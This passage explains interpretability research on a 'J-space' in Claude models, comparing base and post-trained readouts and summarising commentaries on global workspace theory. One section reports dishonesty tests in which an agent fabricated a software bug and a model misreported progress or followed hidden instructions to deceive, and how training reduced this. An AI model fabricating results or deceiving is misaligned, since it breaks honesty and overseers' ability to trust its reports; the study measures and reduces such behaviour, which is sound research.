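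The J-space exists before post-training, but post-training changes what enters it while the model reads. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained Claude model with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The post-trained model's readout at "is" contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

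The researchers repeated the comparison with three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. In ten, the user described something hazardous without noticing the danger, and in seven, the user asked the model to choose an item and keep it secret for now. In the post-trained model, words for its later reaction, or the item it later named, tended to rank at or near the top of the readout during the user's message. In the base model, they mostly ranked that high only once the reply began, although the two models' replies were similar.

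A possible reason is that a post-trained model, unlike a base model, no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it could use the user's tokens to prepare its reply. In the paired-question experiment, Claude might then start preparing the answer "adjective" while it reads the passage. If so, the base model should show the label at fewer of the passage's tokens and mainly where the answer is due. Gurnee and colleagues don't report results on the paired questions for a base model, so the effect of post-training on these labels is inferred.

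They did show that training can put new words into the J-space. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on its answer. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space during tasks where nobody asked the model to reflect.

Training also made the model less dishonest on two tests, scored from 0 to 1. In the first, an agent had fabricated a software bug and the model had to summarise its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. The second test gave the model a role with hidden instructions to deceive. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and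 deleting the vectors for 63 such words raised it only to 0.23. The new words accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the first test and at most part of it on the second.

This is the best available evidence that learning to answer a question can change which words are present in a model's working representations even when the question isn't asked. Researchers could test grammar the same way. They could interrupt a model during ordinary passages, train it to name the tense, and then give it new passages and ask only for the next word. If "past" appeared in its representations, training would have removed the gating for tense, and tense would behave more like the language a passage is written in.

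Ordinary text prediction might also explain why the two differ. In his commentary on the study, Nanda argues that a concept which many parts of the model use should acquire one shared direction, while a concept that passes only from one circuit to another may not need one. In his example, a model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name "Michael Jordan", before it needs to name a sport, because the fact may be useful later.

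The name of a passage's language could be similar, since the language affects the vocabulary and which people and places are likely to come up. Tense mostly affects verb forms, so a narrower circuit might be enough. This would explain why "Spanish" is present by default and "past" is not, but not how a question brings "past" in. If this explanation is right, more of the model's components should read the direction for "Spanish" than the one for "past". The study's connection measurements average over many words, so they don't test this.

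### How the invited commentators interpret entry

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) liken the adjective result to human conscious access. According to their theory, information enters the human workspace through ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either amplifies itself and spreads widely or dies away. Entry should therefore be all or nothing, and a stimulus at the threshold should sometimes enter and sometimes not.

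In their first draft, they wrote that the study had not yet established this kind of entry in Claude. They proposed showing a model images at increasing contrast, to see whether J-space contents switch on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. The later experiment with blended country names partly answers the objection, because the model settled on one reading in most trials. They are still unsure whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

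The paired-question results can't show whether a label's score jumps suddenly or rises gradually, because the top-ten rule only records whether the label is in the top ten. Researchers could test this by adding increasing amounts of a vector that pushes the model towards the naming task and recording the score of "past" at each step. A sudden jump would support the parallel with ignition, while a steady rise would suggest that the question only adjusts how strongly the model represents the label.

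Another of the invited commentaries, by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, is more cautious about the workspace itself. They separate three claims of increasing strength:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive the same information.

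They find strong support for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on later output, so its vectors could all be influential for different reasons and have little else in common. It may also miss contents that have no single-token name, which makes its estimate of the capacity unreliable. They consider the evidence from broadcast heads inconclusive because the published scores are averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. They also note that the study doesn't explain how information enters. On the third claim, they note that the study doesn't show that the model consists of separate modules.

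The first two claims have different implications for how a task brings in a property's name. If the accessible representations are only a loose set, "past" might enter by one route, a character count by another and "Spanish" by a third, so no single explanation would cover them all. Finding the attention heads or units that bring in "past" would then reveal little about dialect or tone. If the representations form a stream, the same components should help bring in several properties, and disabling them should remove several labels at once.

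In their description of global workspace theory, what the workspace already contains also affects what enters next. Researchers could test this by deleting words such as "tense" and "grammar" from the J-space on the question's tokens and checking whether "past" still appears in the passage. If it did, the question would be acting through information the J-lens can't read. This is plausible because J-space directions connect only weakly to the weights that steer attention.
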